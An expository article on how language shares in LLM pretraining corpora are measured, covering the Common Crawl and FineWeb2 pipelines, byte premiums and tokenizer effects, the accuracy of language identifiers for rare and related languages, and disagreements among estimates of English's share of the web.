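# The languages, regions and authors in the pretraining data of large language models

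## What a pretraining corpus is and what a language's share measures

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. In this stage it processes a very large collection of text, called the pretraining corpus, and adjusts its predictions to match what comes next. Shorter stages afterwards teach it to follow instructions. Much of what a model can do depends on the pretraining corpus. Models tend to work better in languages with a lot of text on the web, such as English and Chinese, than in low-resource languages, which have little digital text even if many people speak them.

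Most of the text comes from the web, and a large part of it from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages, and anyone can download it for free. According to a Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of this archive. Developers clean the crawl, remove duplicates and reweight what remains, so the mix of languages in the curated corpus can differ a good deal from that of the crawl.

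A language's share is the proportion of a corpus that is in that language. The figure depends on the stage of processing at which it is measured, the unit of counting and the total used as the denominator.

### From web page to training text

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) document one complete process for turning web crawls into a corpus. They processed 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024 and ended with 20 terabytes of text in about 5 billion documents, each containing the text of one web page. The corpus covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. It leaves out English, for which the same group had already built a separate corpus, FineWeb.

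The selection begins with the crawler, which cannot fetch every page. Common Crawl prioritizes web addresses partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the core of the web's link network. A language whose sites attract few links from elsewhere will probably lose pages at this stage, before any filtering. The crawler also follows robots.txt files, in which site owners can ask crawlers to stay away.

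The next step is text extraction, in which a program strips out the page's code and menus and keeps the running text. Words inside scanned images are lost, so a community that publishes its newspapers as scans contributes little text, however many pages it has.

Language identification then attaches a label to each document. In the FineWeb2 pipeline, a first classifier set aside about 40% of all extracted documents as English, and a second, with labels for 1,880 languages, sorted the other 60%. Pages in a language that has no label are either dropped or labelled as another language. The classifier also gives each label a confidence score, and the developer must choose a cut-off below which documents are discarded. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues got the best model from a cut-off that removed almost 65% of the text labelled as Swahili, so the language's share after the cut-off is a poor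 guide to its share before.

Deduplication keeps one copy from each cluster of near-identical documents, so it shrinks the data most for languages whose pages repeat one another. Quality filters then reject documents that look like poor text, using rules about word length, repeated words or lines without closing punctuation. Thresholds set for English work poorly for other languages, because words have fewer characters on average in Chinese and more in German. Most earlier multilingual corpora used largely the same rules for every language, but Penedo and colleagues set each language's thresholds from its own statistics.

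The last step is weighting. FineWeb2's recipe repeats some documents up to ten times, depending on how many copies the crawl contained and how often the filters rejected documents with that many copies. Developers of multilingual models also set a sampling weight for each language, which determines how often its text appears in training relative to its natural share.

### Pages, words, bytes and tokens

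Counting pages is easiest, but a one-line notice then counts as much as a long article. Counting words gets closer to the amount of text, but Chinese and Thai put no spaces between words, so software has to guess the boundaries, and for many languages no such software exists. For those languages, Penedo and colleagues used the word splitter of the closest related language. Counting bytes measures storage and requires no linguistic decisions. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes as single units. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and different tokenizers give different counts.

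A hypothetical corpus of 80 English pages and 20 Tamil pages, all with the same content, shows how far these counts can diverge. Each English page has 500 words of five letters, and each Tamil page has 300 words of nine letters, since Tamil often expresses in one word what English expresses in several. A space follows every word. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, a Tamil letter three, and a space one in either language. An English page therefore takes 3,000 bytes and a Tamil page 8,400. The example also has two tokenizers. One has a vocabulary built almost entirely from English text and covers five bytes of English per token but only three of Tamil. The other has a vocabulary built from text that includes plenty of Tamil and covers twelve bytes of Tamil per token.

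| Unit | English | Tamil | Tamil share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 80 | 20 | 20.0% |
| Words | 40,000 | 6,000 | 13.0% |
| Bytes | 240,000 | 168,000 | 41.2% |
| Tokens, English-based tokenizer | 48,000 | 56,000 | 53.8% |
| Tokens, tokenizer with good Tamil coverage | 48,000 | 14,000 | 22.6% |

Tamil makes up 13% or 54% of this corpus, depending on how its share is measured. Its share of pages matches its share of content here only because every page holds the same content, which never happens on the real web.

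In real corpora, a language's share also depends on the unit of measurement. In FineWeb2, Russian and Mandarin Chinese have similar numbers of documents (699 million and 636 million) and words (589 billion and 544 billion), but Russian takes up 5.82 terabytes and Chinese 2.42. Russian makes up more than a quarter of the corpus by bytes but about a seventh by documents. Tamil and Croatian are almost the same size, at 37 and 36 gigabytes, but Croatian has more than three times as many words.

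Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, correct byte counts using a language's byte premium, which is the number of bytes the language needs for some content divided by the number English needs for the same content. They compute it from translated texts that match sentence by sentence. The premium depends on how many bytes each character takes and how many characters the language needs. Chinese characters take three bytes each, but a text needs fewer of them, so the two effects partly cancel. They do not for Tamil, which has a premium of 2.73. The premium is 1.82 for Russian, 5.10 for Burmese and 0.99 for Croatian. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, similarly report that the same set of sentences averages 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali.

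Dividing a language's bytes by its premium gives an estimate of its content. In the constructed example, dividing Tamil's 168,000 bytes by its premium of 2.8 gives 60,000, and its share falls back to 20%. In FineWeb2, Croatian and Tamil have nearly equal byte counts, but by this estimate Croatian has about 2.7 times as much content.

The correction seems sound as a measure of content, since the premiums agree closely whether they come from the Bible or from two modern translation collections. It is less clear whether the correction also helps predict what a model learns. When Arnett and colleagues tested this on ten existing multilingual models, the corrected shares predicted scores in each language somewhat better than the uncorrected ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

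### How sampling and token budgets shift the mix

The choice of unit can also alter the corpus itself. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) assembled a training mixture of 5 million documents and 25 gigabytes to compare tokenizers. About a third of its bytes were text in 30 languages other than English, taken from FineWeb2. The sampling program repeatedly picked a source at random according to its weight and took the next whole document from it. The program therefore sampled by document, but the weights followed each language's estimated number of characters in FineWeb2, apparently to reproduce the proportions of the source.

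Sampling documents from each language in proportion to its total characters does not preserve the languages' shares of bytes, because document length counts twice. A language with long documents has more characters, so it is sampled more often, and each sampled document also adds more text. Russian documents in the mixture average about 8,500 bytes and Chinese ones about 3,400. Russian made up 32.9% of these languages' bytes in the source, but 34% of the multilingual documents and 54.2% of the multilingual bytes in the mixture. Chinese fell from 11.8% of the bytes to 3.9%, because its documents are short and its characters take three bytes each, so it gets less weight when text is measured in characters than in bytes. Weighting languages by their number of documents would have roughly preserved the byte shares.

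Russian made up more than half of the multilingual text by bytes, but a reader who saw only the weights would put it at about a third. Meister reports the discrepancy, which did not harm the experiment because every tokenizer was given the same mixture.

Knowing each language's share of a mixture in bytes is not enough to tell how much text in that language a model is trained on. Developers usually fix a token budget, the number of tokens the model processes before training stops. If a tokenizer cuts a language into many small pieces, the same number of tokens covers less of its text. Meister and colleagues could observe this directly because they trained models with 54 different tokenizers on the same mixture, each for about 9.2 billion tokens.

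In their setup, the training program packs documents into sequences of 2,048 tokens and crops those that do not fit. Depending on the tokenizer, it discarded between 30% and 44% of the text the sampler had drawn, and some languages lost more than others. With one tokenizer, Chinese made up a 38% larger share of the training bytes than of the drawn text. With a tokenizer trained only on English, Tamil's share was 41% smaller, falling from about 0.07% of the mixture to about 0.04% of what the model processed.

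Meister and colleagues also compared tokenizers trained with and without a given language. For each of the 30 languages they could test, the model received less text in that language when the tokenizer had been trained without it; in the median case it received 0.82 times as much. Two models with the same published data mix and token budget can therefore have been trained on quite different amounts of Tamil or Korean. A model's published language share is best read as describing one stage of the process, and both the stage and the unit need to be stated.

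### Denominators and baselines

A language's share can depend as much on the denominator as on the unit. The 4.5 gigabytes of Russian in the TokEval mixture make up 54.2% of its multilingual part, about 26% of the multilingual part and English web text combined, and 18.1% of the whole mixture, which also includes mathematics and computer code. The share of English also depends on how text is classified. English web text makes up 36.9% of the mixture, but the English share rises to 53% if the mathematical pages are counted as English too. Code is hard to classify because its keywords and many of its comments are English, though it is not English prose. For questions about languages, a share of natural-language text is probably the most useful figure, provided that the amount of code excluded is also reported.

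Text that the classifier could not label can also be either counted in the total or left out. If a fifth of a corpus has no label, a language with 8% of all the text has 10% of the labelled text. Leaving out the unlabelled text assumes that it has the same mix of languages as the rest, which is doubtful because languages that the classifier handles badly are likely to be overrepresented in it.

Calling a share too large or too small also requires a baseline, and at least four are in use. The first is the number of speakers, based on the idea that a corpus should represent people. It requires a decision about second languages, since someone who speaks both Tamil and English could count once or twice. The second is the number of internet users, which shows whether the people who could have written web pages appear in proportion but builds existing gaps in internet access into the standard.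 The third is existing web text, the natural baseline for checking whether a pipeline has distorted its source. Nobody has a complete count of the web, so a crawl has to stand in for it. The fourth is an equal share for every language, based on the idea that all are equally worth preserving. With more than 7,000 living languages, each would get about 0.014%.

A language's share can be high by one of these baselines and low by another. Tamil has about 0.18% of FineWeb2's bytes, which is more than ten times an equal share but far below Tamil speakers' share of the world's population. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has run a project in which speakers of languages other than English submit web addresses, to counter what it calls the overrepresentation of English. English is overrepresented relative to its number of speakers, but a crawl could be heavily English and still accurately sample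 the text that exists on the web.

### Language, country, culture and author

Language, country, culture and author are four separate properties of a text. Language is the one that software can identify from the words with some reliability. Country may mean where the writer lives, where the publisher is based or where the server is located. Culture covers the names, examples, assumptions and norms in the text. The author has an age, a sex, an education and their own first language. Because the four often go together, people may be tempted to use the language label for all of them.

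Arabic shows why a language's share is a poor measure of how much text comes from a country. FineWeb2 has 294 gigabytes of Standard Arabic, 7.7 of Moroccan Arabic and 2.9 of Egyptian Arabic. Newspapers and official bodies in Egypt and Morocco publish mostly in Standard Arabic, so these figures do not mean that Egyptians wrote less than Moroccans, or that either group wrote little. Their Standard Arabic text is included in the 294 gigabytes, and the label does not distinguish it from text by Saudis or Iraqis. English and Spanish have the same problem on a larger scale.

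The smallest languages show most clearly that a language's share does not measure whose culture the text reflects or who wrote it. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script combinations, about 70%, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A Bible translation is entirely in the local language, but its stories come from the ancient Near East, and a foreign missionary may have translated it. A Wikipedia article may be the work of a volunteer on another continent who learned the language as an adult. Both texts count in full towards the language's share.

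## Identifying the language of each page

A language identifier is a program that labels a text with its language. Nearly every language share is calculated from such labels, so errors in the labels cause errors in the shares. Pages mislabeled as English or Spanish are few compared with the genuine ones, but pages mislabeled as a rare language can outnumber the pages actually written in it.

### How an identifier works

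Most identifiers rely on short sequences of characters, such as "th" and "ing", which are common in English, or "sz" and "cz", which are common in Polish. An identifier learns thousands of these patterns from text whose language is already known.

Many large pipelines use fastText, an open-source text classifier. FineWeb2 uses GlotLID, a fastText model, and *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The program takes the words of a text and every sequence of two to five characters in them, so "essay" yields "es", "ss", "ess", "essa" and so on. Each sequence has a list of 256 numbers, which the program learns in training. To classify a text, the program averages these lists, computes a score for each language from the average, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

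If the highest probability falls below the confidence threshold, the text counts as undetermined. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 roughly halved GlotLID's false-positive rate on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, from 0.15% to 0.07%. This rate is the share of texts in other languages that the program wrongly assigns to a given language. However, a higher threshold also leaves more genuine text unlabelled.

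A probability threshold gives only weak protection against languages missing from the training data. The probabilities add up to 1 across the languages the program covers, so a close relative of the missing language may get a high probability. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) crawled the web for rare languages, and most of the text labelled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the identifier had learned those two languages only in Cyrillic. For a later version of GlotLID, *GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) added 157 labels for unfamiliar scripts, with random strings of characters as training text, and three more for noise such as garbled PDFs.

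Common Crawl uses an older program, Google's Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2), a naive Bayes classifier that compares how often each character sequence occurs in each language's training text. Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, writes that CLD2 has labelled the crawl's pages since August 2018, with up to three of its 160 languages per page. It labels text in languages outside the 160 as other languages. In *Doubt about supported languages in CC*, García Romero (2023) asked about the missing languages. Sebastian Nagel, who had worked on the crawl's labelling code, then ran a Bible passage in Ewe, a West African language, through CLD2, which labelled it as Akan. CLD2 labelled a Montenegrin text as Bosnian when it was in Latin letters and as Serbian when it was in Cyrillic.

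Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, compared these programs and others, and timed most of them on the same computer:

| Identifier | Languages | Texts per second | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 158 | 43,735 | Web pages, not public |
| fastText (version for 218 languages) | 218 | 10,867 | Public datasets, but the compiled collection is not open |
| OpenLID-v2 | 193 | 13,123 | Curated and audited open sources |
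| GlotLID | 1,868 | 3,127 | Curated open sources, mainly Wikipedia, news and religious text |

At these rates, one computer would take about 19 days to label five billion short texts with GlotLID and just over a day with CLD2, but the work is easy to split among machines.

The name fastText also refers to lid.176, an older ready-made model that recognizes 176 languages. According to *CocoonBench* (2026), it was trained on Wikipedia, the volunteer translation site Tatoeba and the news collection SETimes. It is very fast, but it may miss most text in a language it supports. In a small test by a Somali speaker for *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), it recognized 3 of 40 Somali texts. GlotLID did far better, and langdetect, the oldest program in the comparison, scored highest, although with so few texts its lead over GlotLID could be chance.

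### What identifiers learn from religious text

For most rare languages, the only text available in quantity is religious. One collection of Bible translations covers more than 1,000 languages, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report that the language identifier GlotLID is trained only on Bible text for most of its rarest languages. It is then used to identify those languages in very different text, such as football forums and shop listings.

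This probably distorts the corpora as well as the labels. Bible and Wikipedia sites dominate FineWeb2's smallest languages. Some of this must reflect what speakers and missionaries have put online, but an identifier whose only training text in a language is scripture will also find scripture more easily than anything else. In GlotCC, a corpus that Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze built with GlotLID, religious sites similarly account for 44% of the documents in languages with 10 to 99 documents, and for less than 1% in languages with 1,000 or more. The two causes can't be separated in either corpus, because nobody knows how much non-religious text the identifier missed.

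Test scores are also less reliable when the test text resembles the training text. GlotLID does very well on Bible translations, but for the rarest languages there is often no test text that differs much from its training text. Another identifier, Franc, was trained on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It scores 95.9 out of 100 on a test made of those translations, but 61.3 on web text.

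### CommonLID: a test on web text

The web scores come from CommonLID, a collection of web text labeled by native speakers. Breton speakers would have had to read too many random web pages to find any Breton, so Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing labels to choose documents. They used fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID to select up to 1,000 documents each per language from each of two crawls, and added documents from an earlier corpus, MADLAD-400. More than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, marked the passages in their own languages. After cleaning, the collection held 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties.

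About 13% of the lines in the uncleaned data had more than one annotator. The annotators disagreed on 3.2% of these, or 2.3% excluding stray English boilerplate. The human labels therefore seem reliable where annotators overlapped, though many languages had only one volunteer.

The group scored eight identifiers by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the proportion of texts labelled as a language that really are in it. Recall is the proportion of texts in the language that the identifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

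F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. With a precision of 10% and a recall of 90%, for example, F1 is 18%. The scores below are averages that weight every language equally. FLORES+ is a standard test set of sentences from English Wikimedia articles and their professional translations. "Covered" means the languages that the identifier has a label for, with their number in brackets. In the last column, every language without a label scores zero.

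| Identifier | FLORES+, covered | CommonLID, covered | CommonLID, all 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) | 60.4 |
| fastText | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) | 47.4 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) | 49.5 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 (165) | 57.8 (86) | 46.4 |
| Franc | 80.4 (160) | 61.3 (70) | 39.3 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) | 34.3 |
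| AfroLID | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) | 9.2 |

Every program does worse on web text. GlotLID makes some understandable mistakes on lines that contain little besides names. It labelled a list of football clubs as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and the title of a Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans. Common Crawl's announcement of the test, *CommonLID* (2026), adds a French list of hotel-rating categories that an identifier labelled as Maltese.

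CLD2's average of 79.3 and GlotLID's 68.6 are not directly comparable because they cover different languages. If GlotLID matched CLD2's score on 68 languages and averaged 42.6 on 28 harder ones that CLD2 does not cover, its average over all 96 would be 68.6. Counting uncovered languages as zero has the opposite bias, since it rewards a program for having a label even if the label is unreliable. The fairest comparison uses only the languages that both programs cover. On 76 languages common to seven of the eight programs, with all the test collections pooled, GlotLID scores 91.6 and CLD2 84.7. Most of those collections are clean text, so these scores do not settle which program is better on web pages.

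Web text is clearly harder to identify than FLORES+, but the 28-point fall in GlotLID's average overstates the difference for a typical line. Each language has the same weight in the average, although CommonLID has 43,189 lines of Uzbek, eight of Korean and one of Polish. If an identifier finds the one Polish line but also labels nine others as Polish, its F1 for Polish is 18%. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GlotLID on 58 of CommonLID's languages and found that it labelled 94.6% of the lines correctly, yet its average F1 was 83.5%. Some mismatches may also come from the labels. CommonLID has both a general label for Arabic and one for Standard Arabic, and a program that returns one where the annotator chose the other gets no credit.

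Three of the eight programs under test also selected the test pages, so languages that those three miss can enter the test only by accident. Selecting the pages may help the three programs, because they found much of the text, or hurt them, because the test also includes pages they mislabelled.

General-purpose language models can also identify a text's language. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 91.8 to GlotLID's 93.5 on the 76 common languages, but only 66.6 to GlotLID's 90.6 on African languages. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. Cost is also an obstacle to running such a model over billions of pages.

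### Why a rare language fills up with other languages

Even with a low error rate, a language identifier can fill the collection for a rare language mostly with pages in other languages. Suppose 100,000 of a billion web pages are in the rare language, and the identifier finds 90% of them, or 90,000 pages. If it also mislabels 0.1% of the other 999.9 million pages as this language, it adds 999,900 false ones. Only about 8% of the collection is then genuine, and the language appears to have almost eleven times as many pages as it does.

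Caswell and colleagues give the general formula. If *x* is the language's true share of the pages, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

If *f* is 0.006%, GlotLID's average over 1,351 languages in the pooled CommonLID evaluation, the number of false pages falls to about 60,000 and precision rises to 60%. Recall matters much less here, because finding all 100,000 genuine pages would raise precision only to about 63%.

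Ordinary tests hide this problem because they contain similar amounts of text in every language. In a test with 1,000 texts in each of 100 languages, the identifier with the 0.1% rate would find 900 of the texts in the target language and wrongly include 99 others, for an F1 of 90%. On the billion web pages, its F1 would be 15%. Caswell and colleagues' identifier had a median F1 of 96.8% on test data, but when people read samples of what it had collected from the web, the median precision across 17 languages was about 5%.

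Errors come mostly from a few similar languages, so precision depends on how common those languages are. The calculation instead treats every page in another language as equally likely to cause an error. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, resembles English. If 400 million of the billion pages are English and an identifier mistakes 1% of them for Pidgin, English alone contributes 4 million false pages, and precision is about 2%. In a test with equal amounts of text in 1,351 languages, the same confusion would produce a false-positive rate below 0.001%. The 60% figure could therefore be far too optimistic for a language that resembles a much more common one, and too pessimistic for a language that doesn't. In the crawl by Caswell and colleagues, almost 99% of the text labelled as Divehi, which has its own script, was genuine before any further filtering.

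Kargaran and colleagues tested the effect. On a balanced test, 91% of the text that GlotLID labelled as Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, was actually Dzongkha. When they multiplied the amount of Tibetan by 100, as if it were a common language on the web, the figure fell to 9%. Large languages gain from the same imbalance. In another test, with 100 times as much Spanish, the correct share of the text labelled Spanish rose from 34% to 99%.

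A chance overlap in character sequences between two languages can also cause many errors of the same kind. Half of the "Oromo" in the crawl by Caswell and colleagues was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the character sequences in "essay" are also very common in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Keeping only sentences in which at least 20% of the words were on a list of known Oromo words raised precision from 5% to 78%. The same filter did not help with Bhojpuri, where precision stayed at 3 to 4%. For languages that share most of their words with a larger one, Caswell and colleagues propose looking for distinctive words, such as "wetin" in Nigerian Pidgin.

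### Related languages and mixed pages

Speakers of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian mostly understand one another. The language identifier OpenLID-v2 had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic but none for Serbian in Latin script, which many Serbs use. HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual web corpus, used OpenLID-v2, and a manual inspection found that half of the text labeled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) added the missing label, but the three languages remain hard to separate. On speeches from the three countries' parliaments, only 12% of what the new version labeled Bosnian was Bosnian. In a sample of the mistakes, about a fifth of the texts had no feature that would let even a native speaker tell which of the languages they were in.

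In cases like these, asking for a single correct label makes little sense. A Norwegian speaker who reread a test set for Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, found that 40% of the texts were also valid in the other form, Bokmål. When the varieties do differ, an identifier specialized in one group of languages can help. Common Crawl (2026) describes a project that separates 11 varieties of Nahuatl, a language of Mexico, with about 90.6% accuracy.

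Arabic poses the same problem at a much larger scale. Writers move between Standard Arabic and their own dialect, often within a sentence. On a test with nine Arabic varieties, only 18% of the text that the first GlotLID labelled as Standard Arabic was Standard Arabic. Speakers disagree as well. About 60% of the CommonLID lines with two conflicting human labels were labelled as two kinds of Arabic. Fedorova and colleagues merged eight Arabic dialects into one label, which avoids false precision but means the dialects can't be measured separately. FineWeb2's figures for gigabytes of Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are rough at best, because neither programs nor people draw the boundaries between varieties consistently.

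Developers can also run two identifiers and keep only the text that both label the same way. Fedorova and colleagues found that requiring agreement between OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID gave the lowest false-positive rates on standard tests, and HPLT 4.0 uses this method. But on posts by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, the two identifiers never gave the same label, so this rule would have discarded every post. In a test on Italian regional languages, it removed 45% of the Venetian text. Stricter labelling makes a corpus cleaner but reduces the measured share of languages with close relatives.

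Many pages contain more than one language, but most corpora give each page a single label and count all its text towards that language. An Indonesian blog, for example, may have English menus, comments that switch between Indonesian and English, and a quotation in Arabic. CommonLID's annotations had the same problem. Volunteers labelled the phrase "Post a Comment" as Indonesian, Malayalam, Vietnamese, Swahili and English, presumably because they had selected whole pages at once. CommonLID removed such lines with an English detector, but exempted five languages, including Irish and Shona, because the detector mistook too much of their text for English.

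One remedy is to label each line and discard pages whose lines get different labels, although this also discards bilingual pages. MixLID instead labels every word or part of a word. On sentences that mix two languages, Hong and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.2%, against 71.6% for the next best program. MixLID covers 111 language-script combinations, but the test sentences came from only 11 language pairs, seven of which combine English with Danish, Swedish or another western European language. Counting the words in each language within a page is therefore feasible for large languages, but not yet for most small ones.

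### How bad the corpora were, and what has improved

In *Quality at a Glance*, the best-known manual check of multilingual web corpora, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had people judge about 100 sentences from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. Fewer than half of the sentences were correct in 44 of the 65 languages they checked in CCAligned and in 19 of the 20 they checked in WikiMatrix. Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct sentences. They also found that people who did not speak a language well could easily spot the problems, so the datasets' developers could have caught many of them by looking at samples.

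The figures for CCAligned and WikiMatrix overstate the errors in language identification, because both datasets pair sentences with translations and a pair could also fail if the translation did not match. In WikiMatrix, mismatched pairs made up about two thirds of the samples on average.

Later corpora label languages more accurately, at least by their makers' own checks. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze inspected 653 of the language collections in GlotCC. On average, 93% of the text in a collection was in the right language, and at least half of the collections were entirely correct. Penedo and colleagues checked FineWeb2 against word lists for about 1,900 languages and found that the text for most of these languages was largely free of other languages. But word lists are poor at telling closely related languages apart, so this check can miss errors like the Serbian text that filled HPLT 3.0's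 Bosnian collection.

Language identifiers have improved most in coverage, from fewer than 200 languages in many older programs to about 2,000. They now also have labels for noise, which used to be labelled as whichever small language it resembled. Progress on unfamiliar kinds of text is slower. *ConLID* (Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) gained 3.2 percentage points for low-resource languages on text unlike the training data. GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' association, and the French company Pleias have released an open identifier for 334 languages, 61 of them African.

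### Checking the labels

Anyone with access to a corpus can check its language labels by sampling each language separately. A random sample of the whole corpus would contain almost nothing from the rare languages. Caswell and colleagues drew between 100 and 1,000 sentences per language. If a language's share is measured in pages, the sample should also consist of pages. Sampling after all the filters have been applied shows what a model will be trained on.

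People who speak the language then read the sample. If the language has a close relative, the readers need to know both well enough to tell them apart, and the form should let them mark a text as valid in either language, as mixed, or as not language. Having a second person read part of the sample shows how much the judgements depend on the reader.

Precision should be reported for each language, along with the sample size. If 90 of 100 sampled pages are correctly labeled, the true precision probably lies between 83% and 94%. With 900 of 1,000, it probably lies between 88% and 92%. An average across languages hides the ones with low precision, and weighting it by the amount of data in each language hides them almost completely.

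Precision can also be used to correct a language's measured size. Multiplying the number of labelled pages by precision gives the number of genuine pages in the collection, and dividing that by recall estimates how many there were before labelling. In the example with the 0.006% error rate, the identifier labels about 150,000 pages, of which 60%, or 90,000, are genuine. Dividing 90,000 by a recall of 0.9 gives the original 100,000. Recall is much harder to measure on the web than precision, because the missing pages are scattered among the other languages' collections. Some of them can be found by searching the undetermined pages and the collections of the most closely related large languages.

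## Measuring the languages of the crawled web

Common Crawl publishes a table of languages with each release of its archive. The table counts HTML pages by primary language, the first language that the language detector CLD2 returns, so a page with a Tamil article and English comments counts for only one of the two. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, lists the shares for the March 2026 crawl of 1.97 billion pages. English has 41.06%, followed by German with 5.98%, Japanese with 5.72%, Chinese with 4.99%, Spanish with 4.66% and French with 4.61%. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) gives Russian a similar share, 6.5%, in figures collected in late 2025. The newest crawl, from October 2026, is similar in size, and its shares are probably within one or two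 percentage points of these.

Shares drop steeply below the large languages. Korean has 0.84%, Arabic 0.65%, Tamil 0.049% and Kinyarwanda 0.003%. Fijian and Dzongkha each have 0.0001%, or about 2,000 pages. The identifier's errors strongly affect figures this small, and Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2 probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Even so, across the languages they tested, models' translation quality correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's share (r = 0.86).

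### A second count and the trend

Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, made a separate count by sampling 100,000 Common Crawl documents of more than 1,000 characters and identifying their languages with fastText. English made up 43.0% of the sample, Russian 9.8%, German 6.4%, French and Spanish 5.1% each, Japanese 4.2% and Chinese 4.1%.

The two counts agree on English to within two percentage points, but Russian's share in the sample is one and a half times its share in the official figures. That gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error for a share near 10% in a random sample of this size is about 0.2 percentage points. The minimum document length probably explains part of it, because it lets through more of the long Russian documents and fewer documents in compact scripts such as Chinese and Japanese, which have lower shares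 in the sample than in the official table. The choice of language identifier and crawl may account for the rest.

Sampling takes little compute, and the minimum length keeps out stubs and error pages. But sampling works only for languages with many pages. If about 0.005% of pages are in Amharic, a sample of 100,000 pages contains about five in Amharic.

Official shares go back only to August 2018, when Common Crawl began labelling pages by language. The English share seems to have fallen slowly in recent years. *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset of text and images in Indian languages built from crawls of 2013 to 2023, puts English at around 46% of the archive's documents. Wilson and colleagues report 42.1% for late 2025, and the March 2026 figure is a point lower. The 46% is a rounded figure for the archive as a whole, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Common Crawl also reports that a wrong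 setting kept some two-level country domains (endings like co.uk) out of certain crawls between September 2022 and October 2023. This could have moved the English share in either direction, depending on which countries lost pages.

W3Techs, a service that surveys websites and the technologies they use, publishes a longer series. According to its *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English was the language of 51.2% of sites in January 2018, 63.6% in 2022 and 49.4% in 2026. A change in which sites W3Techs surveyed, or in how it labelled them, is a much more likely cause of this rise and fall than a change in the web itself, because other languages also swung in ways that real websites don't. Portuguese fell from 2.6% to 0.7% and then rose to 4.1%, and German fell from 5.6% to 2.0% and then rose to 5.9%, while Turkish and Persian roughly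 doubled or more and then fell back. The series is therefore a poor guide to the trend between 2018 and 2026.

### Why the estimates of English run from 20% to 50%

The W3Techs figures are also disputed. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of sites in August 2026 and Chinese at 1.3%. The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI), a research group, has long criticized such counts. Its *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) puts English at about 20% of pages on the whole web and Chinese at about 19%. It also gives separate figures for the million most visited sites on Tranco, a public ranking.

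| Language | Common Crawl, pages | W3Techs, sites | OBDILCI, top million sites | OBDILCI, whole web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.1% | 49.5% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Chinese | 5.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Spanish | 4.7% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| German | 6.0% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Russian | 6.5% (late 2025) | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Hindi | about 0.2% | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each method counts. Suppose a Swiss retailer's website has an English home page, 100 pages in English, and 900 pages each in German, French and Italian. W3Techs usually looks only at the home page, so it records one English site. A count of language versions gives English one out of four, or 25%. A full count of pages gives English 100 out of 2,800, or 3.6%. A crawler that stops after 50 pages, most of them close to the home page, may find mostly English.

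By OBDILCI's figures, 33.7% of the top million sites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each. An average hundred of the top million sites would therefore have about 66 + 34 × 7 = 304 language versions, or roughly three per site. But the W3Techs shares add up to almost exactly 100%, so W3Techs must count nearly every site under only one language.

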